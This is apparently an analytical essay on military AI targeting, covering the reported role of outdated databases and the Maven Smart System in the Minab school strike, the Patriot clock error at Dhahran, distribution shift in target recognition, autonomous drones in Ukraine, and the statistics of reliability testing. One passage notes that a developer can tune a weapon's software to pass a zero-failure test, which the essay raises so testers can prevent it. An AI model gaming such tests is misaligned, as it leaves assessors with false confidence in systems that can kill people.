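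A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. An indiscriminate attack is, roughly, one that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military target, so the finding does not require that anyone meant to hit a school. The United States has denied the mission's claims, according to Outlook India.

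The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that officials meant to withhold the results until after the November elections at the earliest. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but this would achieve little while the Pentagon calls the report unfinished. No findings appear to have been published since.

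Almost everything known about the decisions behind the strike comes from unnamed officials who spoke to a few news organisations, mainly Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times, CNN and the New York Times. Many other outlets have repeated these accounts, which makes them look better confirmed than they are.

### A record that nobody updated

In 2013, the school building was still part of the military compound. Satellite images show that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Brumfiel (2026). By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted structures, a football field and markings for children's activities, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The school had also been online for years and had its own website. Four days after the strike, Brumfiel quoted an expert who had studied satellite images and suspected that military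 planners had not updated their target list.

Unnamed officials have since supported that guess, saying the military's main target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the database, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

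This type of problem was already known. The MIDB database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on staff entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and in 2020 GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab record was not unusually out of date by comparison.

Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The New York Times reported that they used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images from about 2019 should have shown the wall and the football field, so the images may have been older or less clear than reported, or the reviewers may have seen a playground and not recognised it. Newer images would fix only the first of these problems.

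### The people who approved the target

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site before the launch. The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. If so, each group assessed whether attacking an IRGC building was sensible and lawful without checking whether the site was one.

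CNN's sources said the targeting systems contained warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school.

These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Reviewers who had seen a warning had reason to doubt the record, so their confidence in it would be less excusable. Both accounts may be true if such warnings were so common that staff ignored them, much as officers learn to ignore a warning system that often raises false alarms. When much of a database is old, a warning about age is little help in finding which entries are wrong. This is a guess, and it is not publicly known who saw a warning about the Minab site.

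American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting this target.

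A team that specialises in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme from 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a few posts, and none of its members reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources.

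Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. That is plausible, but ten people could not have examined more than 1,000 targets carefully in a few days. The team would have helped most if it had mapped schools and clinics near Iranian bases months earlier, when there was no rush.

### What Maven contributed

The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, combines intelligence from more than 150 data inputs and helps staff choose and rank targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

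Maven's role in targeting this site is less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. There is no public evidence that software made the decision to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions on targets, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed this was true in Minab. So the operation was apparently semi-autonomous, like the Vincennes shootdown.

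Officials familiar with the inquiry blame overreliance on AI, as well as old intelligence and images, haste and staff cuts. They say that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory information. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract requires.

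According to Livingstone, former officials told Semafor that data maintained by people was to blame. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

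Much of this can be true at once. Maven may have done what Palantir designed it to do while its users wrongly assumed that it did more. In that case the software itself was not faulty, but Central Command's use of it was still part of the cause. Palantir has an interest in clearing the software because it has contracts to protect, and officers may prefer to blame a machine.

This kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that analysts had misidentified the building and that the databases used to check targets did not have the embassy's correct location. China did not accept that the attack was a mistake. If the American account is right, outdated data could lead to this kind of accident despite several rounds of review, long before Maven existed.

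AI probably made target checking worse in 2026 because it let planners prepare more targets than their staff could check and gave the staff a reason to think something else was checking for them.

### How one error can look like agreement

Software such as Maven can gather the database entry, coordinates, images and a priority ranking into a single file. Because the file is complete, it looks to a reviewer as if somebody has checked it. But if every part takes the building's identity from the same database entry, the parts will agree even if the entry is wrong. Even 150 inputs don't confirm the building's identity if only one of them indicates what it is.

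Adding reviewers may remove few errors if they all rely on the same outdated data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and four reviewers in turn each have a 50% chance of catching any error that reaches them. If they use unrelated sources, each reviewer halves the remaining errors on average, leaving about 1. If all four look at the same entry and the same old pictures, they will tend to miss the same errors. In the worst case, the last three find nothing new, and 10 wrong targets remain. The commander sees four approvals in both cases, so the number of approvals doesn't show whether the checks were independent.

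Automation bias, which affected the Patriot crews in 2003, makes errors from outdated data harder to correct, because a polished file gives a reviewer less reason to look for other evidence. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. That is good advice, but it would have done little to help a reviewer in the Minab case who had no conflicting information and no time to find any.

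### Time for each target

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. According to Bloomberg's sources, negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, so staff had only days to assess and approve the targets. A Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder put the number hit in the first days at over 3,000.

The number of people who reviewed the targets and the time they spent are not public, but an invented example shows what happens when the number of targets grows and the staff does not. Suppose 20 analysts each work 10 hours a day for three days, so they have 600 hours to divide among all the targets. Suppose also that it takes two hours to check properly what a building is, because the analyst has to find recent pictures, search unconnected databases and look the place up online. If 2% of records are wrong and the analysts choose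 at random which targets to check fully, the results are as follows.

| Targets | Time for each | Share that can get a full check | Wrong records | Wrong records without a full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 hours | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 300 | 2 hours | 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 36 minutes | 30% | 20 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 12 minutes | 10% | 60 | 54 |

The staff can check up to 300 targets. Beyond that, unchecked errors grow faster than the number of targets. For example, tripling the targets from 1,000 to 3,000 nearly quadruples the unchecked errors. Critics made a similar point at a hearing in Washington in September, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

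Software that gathers and ranks targets faster doesn't shorten the two-hour check. It can even leave less time for checking, because commanders who receive 1,000 finished files may want to use them all.

Haste better explains why nobody caught the mistake in February than why it was still there. The school had been behind its own wall for about ten years, and the analyst's note was about seven years old, so someone could have corrected the entry long before then, without time pressure.

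### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The most detailed public account, 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, relays a Russian news agency's summary of a Bloomberg report. It describes new open data sources for tracking where civilians are, dozens of adjustments to Maven, and AI checks of what a building is used for. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has also built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

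Using AI to fix this problem is a sound idea, even though AI has been partly blamed for it. The Minab reviewers lacked a source of information that didn't depend on the old database, and open data is one. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. A program that searched the web for every address on the target list might well have found the school's website, and it could have checked 1,000 sites overnight.

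Whether it works depends on how often the check misses a civilian building and how often it raises a false alarm, and neither rate is public. Suppose that, in the example above, the software flags 90% of the wrong records but also 20% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 targets, it would flag 18 wrong records and 196 correct ones. Fully checking all 214 would take 428 hours, which the analysts can manage, and only two wrong records would get through unflagged, instead of 14.

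With 3,000 targets, though, the software flags 642 records, which would take 1,284 hours to check, and the analysts have only 600. Commanders would then have to drop targets, delay the attack or approve strikes despite the warnings. CNN's sources say some commanders approved strikes despite warnings in February, and better warnings would not help if commanders overrode them to save time.

Open data also has gaps. The school was easy to find online, but a new clinic in a village may have no website, and a family that moves into an abandoned barracks will not announce it. If staff treat the absence of a flag as proof that a building is military, they will repeat the mistake they reportedly made with Maven, though with some justification, since checking will by then be one of its functions.

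Some defence officials and experts have privately warned that another strike like Minab remains likely, according to 72news.ru. This may be partly because the reported changes mostly add checks at the end of the process, while the old entries remain in the database at the start. Connecting the analysts' tools to that database would have let reviewers see the 2019 note. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both MIDB and MARS, about the flaws and the delayed replacement, its spokesperson did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

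## Why a weapon that passes its tests can fail in battle

The database entry for the school in Minab was correct when written, but became wrong because the building changed. Test results can go out of date in a similar way. Passing a test under certain conditions is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform under conditions that nobody tried.

### What a test range leaves out

The people who run a test range have to keep it safe and affordable, so they control most of what happens there. A battlefield differs from a test range in several ways at once.

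| | Typical test | Battle |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and terrain | A clear day on familiar ground | Snow, fog, dust and smoke on ground that looks different |
| Length of use | Hours | Days or weeks without a restart |
| Jamming | Limited, because it also disrupts civilian radios | As strong as the enemy can make it |
| Decoys | Few, and the testers know where they are | Many, built to fool this particular sensor |
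| Civilians | Range staff keep them out | People, cars and airliners among the targets |
| Equipment | Working and recently serviced | Worn, damaged or missing parts |
| Crews | Rested, and expecting a target soon | Tired, frightened or bored |
| Enemy | Soldiers who play a part by agreed rules | People who study the weapon and look for its weak points |

Operational tests with ordinary troops close some of these gaps, but rarely all of them at once. This matters because separate problems can combine to cause an accident, as in 2003, when failed identification equipment and missing communications gear both contributed to the loss of the British Tornado.

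The Pentagon also grades new technology on a readiness scale from 1 to 9. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A prototype can reach level 7 by working in an operational environment, but an AI component that does so can still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They write that AI failures depend more on context than those of mechanical systems, which usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways. Weapons without AI can also meet conditions their designers had not planned for.

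### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and no Patriot missile was fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot battery was guarding the Dhahran air base. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the battery's failure to a rounding error in how it kept time.

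The weapon did nothing, so this was a failure of the "always" half of the always/never dilemma rather than an accidental use. It happened because the crew met conditions the designers hadn't expected, and the same kind of mismatch can just as easily make a weapon fire at the wrong target.

When a Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next, and the radar searched only that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time. The clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, so the computer had to multiply the count by one tenth to get seconds.

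Computers store fractions in binary, and one tenth in binary never ends (0.000110011...), just as one third never ends in decimal. The Patriot's computer had only 24 bits for each number, so it cut the fraction short. GAO's figures match a stored value of 209,715 ÷ 2,097,152, or about 0.0999999046, which is too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error was:

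3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers a long distance in a third of a second. GAO gives the resulting shifts in the range gate.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances assume a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the rounded speed GAO quotes elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the last shift would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its width, which took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. By GAO's figures, its gate was then about two and a half gate widths from where the Scud would be.

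Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to move it every few hours so that the enemy couldn't find it. The error grows with both the target's speed and the system's running time. After an hour it was 7 metres even for a Scud, so a test that followed the original requirements would probably have found nothing wrong. In the Gulf, the targets flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft, and the batteries stayed in one place for days.

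The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On February 11, the office in charge of the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought the Israelis were using the system in an unusual way and assumed that other crews didn't run it for so long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on February 16. Five days later, they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging flights and ground transport in wartime.

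The crew could have managed without the new software by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, but nobody had told them when to do it. A shift of 20% in eight hours means 50% in 20 hours, but the officials who had the Israeli figure had not done that calculation. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have let the battery track the Scud, although the battery might still have failed to hit it.

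The warning came from Israel because American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their own batteries, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. In a wider review later in 1992, GAO found that the Defense Department's software testing was often flawed. Some programmes tested against inaccurate models, and others did not test the whole system together.

### When the mix of scenes changes

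Engineers could find the Patriot's fault by reading the program. Faults in machine-learning software are harder to find this way, because the software derives its rules from examples and no single line of code contains the mistake. The software's accuracy depends on how closely the battlefield resembles those examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of distribution shift, or differences between the training data and the conditions of use.

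In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers stay the same. A tank in snow is still a tank, even if the software was trained only on tanks in sand. The paper's own example of changed surroundings is a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout are different.

In a label shift, the proportions of different objects change. American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 were allowed to run with so much automation because heavy missile attacks were expected, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. They met mostly friendly aircraft instead.

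In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, a lorry that carried vegetables last month may carry ammunition today and look the same from above.

An invented example shows how much a change of scenes can matter. Suppose a program that identifies vehicles is wrong about 2% of those in clear view and 30% of those behind smoke, nets or trees. Its overall error rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs. If 95% of the test scenes are clear and 5% are obscured, the error rate is:

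0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

If only 40% of the scenes in battle are clear, it becomes:

0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 30% = 18.8%

Errors become more than five times as common, although the program is identical and the testers measured it correctly. The overall error rate of 3.4% doesn't help a commander whose scenes differ from those in the test. If the testers report separate rates of 2% for clear scenes and 30% for obscured ones, he can estimate the error rate for his own conditions. If he can accept at most 5% errors, for instance, he could use the program as long as no more than about 11% of the scenes were obscured.

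This example is kind to the testers, because they included some obscured scenes. If it snows in the battle and the test had no snow, there is no error rate to put into the formula. (How many obscured scenes it takes to trust the 30% is a separate, statistical problem.)

### How far accuracy has fallen

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described a trial of an experimental program for recognising targets. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time.

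Simpson was more worried that the program still reported 90% confidence. A user who believed that figure would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications but would get about 75. An operator can allow for likely errors when a program reports low confidence, but this program's score gave no such warning.

The trial is old now, and few details of it are public. Defense One doesn't give the number of images or the accuracy for the first sensor. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change lowered the accuracy. Military Times has since described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a change of sensor during a test.

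The figures for Maven, the American programme that led to the Maven Smart System, come from operations, but most are no longer current. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an early result from combat trials, and *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, gives one for Afghanistan. The figures for the Philippines and Ukraine come from an interview with Manson in The Wire China.

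| Where | Reported accuracy | What was unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| First week of combat trials | About 80% | Not stated |
| Afghanistan | 70% | Little; early training footage came largely from the Middle East |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Green jungle and different objects |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | Snow, Russian tanks, and tanks with their turrets blown off |

None of these accounts defines "accuracy". Low accuracy could mean that a program misses seven tanks in ten, or that it reports seven false tanks for every three real ones. The second kind of error is much more likely to kill somebody by accident. Manson also says the Maven team had no baseline for human analysts, so it struggled to tell whether the algorithms were better or worse than people. The drop in accuracy from one place to another is therefore more informative than any single figure.

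Recent research has measured such drops in more controlled conditions. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested networks that identify vehicles in radar images. On a standard set of ten military vehicles, which researchers have used for more than 25 years, a modern network was right 99.1% of the time. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and left only a thin frame of ground around each one, the network was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground in the training images was so similar to the ground in the test images that the network could use it to tell the vehicles apart.

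That clue would be missing on a battlefield. Shaya trained a network on a newer collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle, using images from two simple scenes. It was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in three cluttered scenes that were not in its training data. When it was given only the vehicle part of each image, its accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of its errors. A network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, and its accuracy in the new scenes was 16.8%.

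Shaya's results on viewing angle make the Air Force trial less surprising. Networks trained on vehicles seen from one angle were right more than 80% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

When no vehicle type had training images near the test angle, the network was right 22.4% of the time. When most types had such images and a few didn't, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network mostly mistook them for the types with better coverage. An army can photograph its own trucks from every side, but it will have few pictures of an enemy's newest missile launcher. Adding more pictures of the trucks might make the program worse at recognising the launcher. This result comes from a single researcher, Shaya, who used civilian vehicles for this part, so the effect needs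 checking on military ones.

Infrared sensors have similar trouble. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) tested one detector on four sets of images and measured how much the area it marked overlapped the real target. The scores ranged from 0.608 to 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper links the drop to a set of images of tiny ships taken from space, which differ greatly from the images researchers normally use.

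The best remedy seems to be data from the place where the weapon will be used. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) tested software that finds vehicles in infrared pictures from drones. Adding real infrared images from two new areas to the training data raised the software's score by 16.7 points in one area and 26.7 in the other. Colour photographs of the same areas, converted to grey, added about 8 points in each. Artificial infrared images made from such photographs also recovered part of the score lost in the new areas, though the program that made them sometimes shifted the vehicles' positions in the picture.

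These are research networks. Current military systems may be more accurate, but armed forces publalmost nothing about their accuracy. Still, the drops in accuracy appear with different sensors, datasets and methods, so a military that claims to have avoided them should be able to show results from unfamiliar places.

### An enemy who studies the weapon

Unlike the weather, an enemy will look for whatever the weapon does badly. In the example above, 60% of the scenes in battle were obscured. If the enemy learns that smoke and nets defeat the program, he can try to obscure everything, and the error rate will rise towards 30%. Even a test that copied the last battle perfectly would be out of date once the enemy changed his behaviour.

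In Ukraine, both sides have used electronic warfare against each other's drones. Most attack drones originally needed a radio link so that a pilot could see the drone's video and steer it. Jamming drowns out that link, so a drone that flew well on a test range without jamming can lose contact with its pilot just before it reaches its target. One answer was to connect the pilot to the drone by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Manson points out that cables aren't expected to work in a war over Taiwan, and Americans who want autonomous weapons use that as an argument for them.

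Another answer was onboard software that completes the last part of a drone's attack after a pilot has chosen the target. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units have begun to use drones of this kind, which resist jamming. Some Russian designs go further and have no operator link to jam. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no equipment for operator control in intercepted V2U drones. The drones carried computers powerful enough to choose targets, and seemed to use visual markings to coordinate with one another.

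Jamming has pushed designers from semi-autonomous weapons towards fully autonomous ones, which can do more damage and which nobody can call off. A piloted drone usually crashes or misses when jamming cuts it off, but an autonomous drone that mistakes a bus for a military truck will attack the bus.

Ukrainian companies told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to an operator, and one said this was to protect civilians. Their government has been less strict. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said these tests killed no civilians. His claim is hard for outsiders to check, particularly if the weapons send back no data.

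### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Experts and Ukrainian officers cited in a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), think operators programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. They think that once it was close, software on board chose the exact aim point, most likely the propane tanks. The drone didn't reach the tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

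Somebody deliberately sent an armed drone to a civilian gas station, where it might have killed more people if it had hit the propane tanks. It would therefore be misleading to list these deaths as an accident of automation. But the drone hit something that apparently neither its operators nor its software had aimed at, so the crash is useful evidence of how such a weapon behaves outside a test.

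Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives reasons to think no pilot was flying the drone. The drones, a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas, and none transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its stored images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack.

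The missing antennas make a remote pilot very unlikely. The claim that software chose the target depends on the code, since a drone without a pilot could also fly to fixed coordinates. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. The account is probably right, since it fits the physical evidence and similar drones had turned up in Ukraine before. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

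The drone seems to have failed at flying to its target. Its software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly but steered into a wall on the way. If so, a test of how well it recognised tanks would not have predicted these deaths. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". A simulated gas station may well have lacked the building next door, although nobody has shown that this caused the crash. One crash doesn't show how often such drones fail, though Ukrainian officials said that some of the others did not explode.

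The drone doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of control. A person chose the gas station, and the software chose what to hit there. The drone's makers could call it semi-autonomous because a person had selected the target, but the software's choice mattered a great deal to the people near the station.

### Correcting weapons in combat

Ukraine told reporters that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. This is a brutal way to test drones, but it exposes them to real buildings, real weather and an enemy trying to stop them. Many weapons builders would say they can correct faults faster in combat than on any test range, and there is good evidence for this.

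The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the 1991 war. It released the correction for the clock five days after the Israeli data arrived. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms had not been adapted to snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images and pressed companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on pictures of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026). The detection scores recovered, though Manson told The Wire China that this took time. CSIS finds that Russia expands production of new drone designs only after they have worked in battle. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) describes Ukraine as a "live-fire lab" for officials, engineers and investors.

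This argument is persuasive for weapons that fail harmlessly. If a drone loses its signal and drops into an empty field, its makers lose some money and learn from the failure. The argument is much less persuasive when the failure kills people, as at Dhahran, where 28 soldiers died while the correction was in transit.

Designers also learn from combat only what they can observe. In the Dhahran case, the crucial data existed because Israeli commanders had used recorders, though American commanders had not. An autonomous drone with no antenna can't transmit what it detected or why it turned, so its makers may learn little beyond whether something exploded, unless another drone is watching. In Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainians recovered the computers, the terrain images and the code, so they may have learned more from the failures than the designers did.

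Corrections come too late for the first days of a war, when an army may use its weapons most heavily. Manson calls it critical that algorithms already suit the terrain and the enemy's equipment by then. In the war with Iran, even a program that engineers could retrain overnight would have made its first day's mistakes before they could correct it.

The alternative is to collect the right data before a war. In 2023, the Maven team began a large effort to gather images of Chinese ships, and later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Manson, accuracy is still lower than anyone would like. A drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera.

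She says some planners would accept more mistakes at sea than on land because civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone. Their departure would reduce the danger to bystanders but not to American crews in the same waters. The images also come from peacetime, when Chinese crews have no reason to disguise their ships.

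## How much a test programme can prove

Even a test range that reproduced a battle perfectly would leave some doubt, because testers can run only a limited number of trials. If an autonomous weapon flies 500 realistic missions without attacking anything it shouldn't, it may still make such an attack about once in every 170 missions.

### The bound for zero failures

Let *p* be the chance that a mission ends in an unintended attack. The chance of a clean mission is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean missions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

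(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Average unintended attacks in 2,000 missions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

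Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more than four years at 20 a day. One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95% chance of being that safe. An assessor needs an estimate from before the test to work out that chance, just as an officer needs a base rate to interpret an alarm.

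If an assessor thinks a weapon's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 missions or 1 in 100,000, then after 500 trials without a failure, the higher rate still has a 38% chance of being the true one. If the higher rate had been 1 in 100, the same trials would have cut its probability to under 1%. So 500 trials are likely to expose a bad weapon, but they do little to distinguish a fairly safe one from a very safe one.

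Because so much depends on the starting estimate, the same paper proposes a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs he can defend, and the calculation uses the starting estimate consistent with them that gives the least confidence in the result. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), an assessor who already has fairly high confidence in a vehicle could use this method to reduce the testing to a feasible amount. The method would help more with a new version of a familiar missile than with a new kind of AI, for which there is little earlier evidence.

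A clean run can also result from luck. If 20 companies each submit a weapon that fails 0.6% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets through 500 trials without a failure. Developers can also tune a system to pass, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out. For example, a company could pass a test that counts only wrongful attacks by making its target-recognition software so cautious that it almost never identifies an enemy. Testers can prevent this by making the company lock its settings before the test and by counting missed targets too.

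### Why trials of AI count for less

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the weapon stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for weapons that use AI.

Copies of a weapon that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If testers fly ten drones past each of 50 scenes, they have 500 flights, but all ten drones may react the same way to a given scene. In the worst case, the flights count as only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. Its model includes a separate unknown for the chance that a system fails again immediately after a failure.

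Trials also tend to miss rare conditions, even when testers choose the trials at random. If a weapon always fails in a situation that occurs in 1 mission in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 random trials won't include it, and an 86% chance that it will come up at least once in 2,000 real missions. Distribution shift makes this worse, since a test range may exclude the situation.

Software updates are the third problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires all the trials behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If a company updates a drone every month and runs 500 trials without a failure on each version, it will have 6,000 clean trials after a year. It might then claim a failure rate below 0.05%, but only 500 of those trials tested the current version, so they only support a claim that its failure rate is below 0.6%.

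*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a possible reason to keep some of the older test results. If a separate safety system without machine learning catches most dangerous errors, it may keep the overall failure rate low and roughly constant while the AI changes. But an update can change which errors the AI makes, and the safety system may not catch the new errors.

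### Simulation and the Pentagon's digital models

Simulation is the obvious way to reach 30,000 trials. Browne and Bailey think an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to build statistical confidence. The US Army's test command already models its vehicle ranges digitally, according to GAO. It can run far more trials this way than on the real ranges, including in weather that the real range doesn't have that day.

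Flying 30,000 simulated missions without a failure only establishes that the failure rate is low in the simulator. Testers can check the simulator by running a few hundred missions both in it and in real flight, then comparing the results. If the results match, the simulator is probably reliable for similar missions. This check can't cover missions that are too dangerous or expensive to fly, which are the ones testers most need to simulate.

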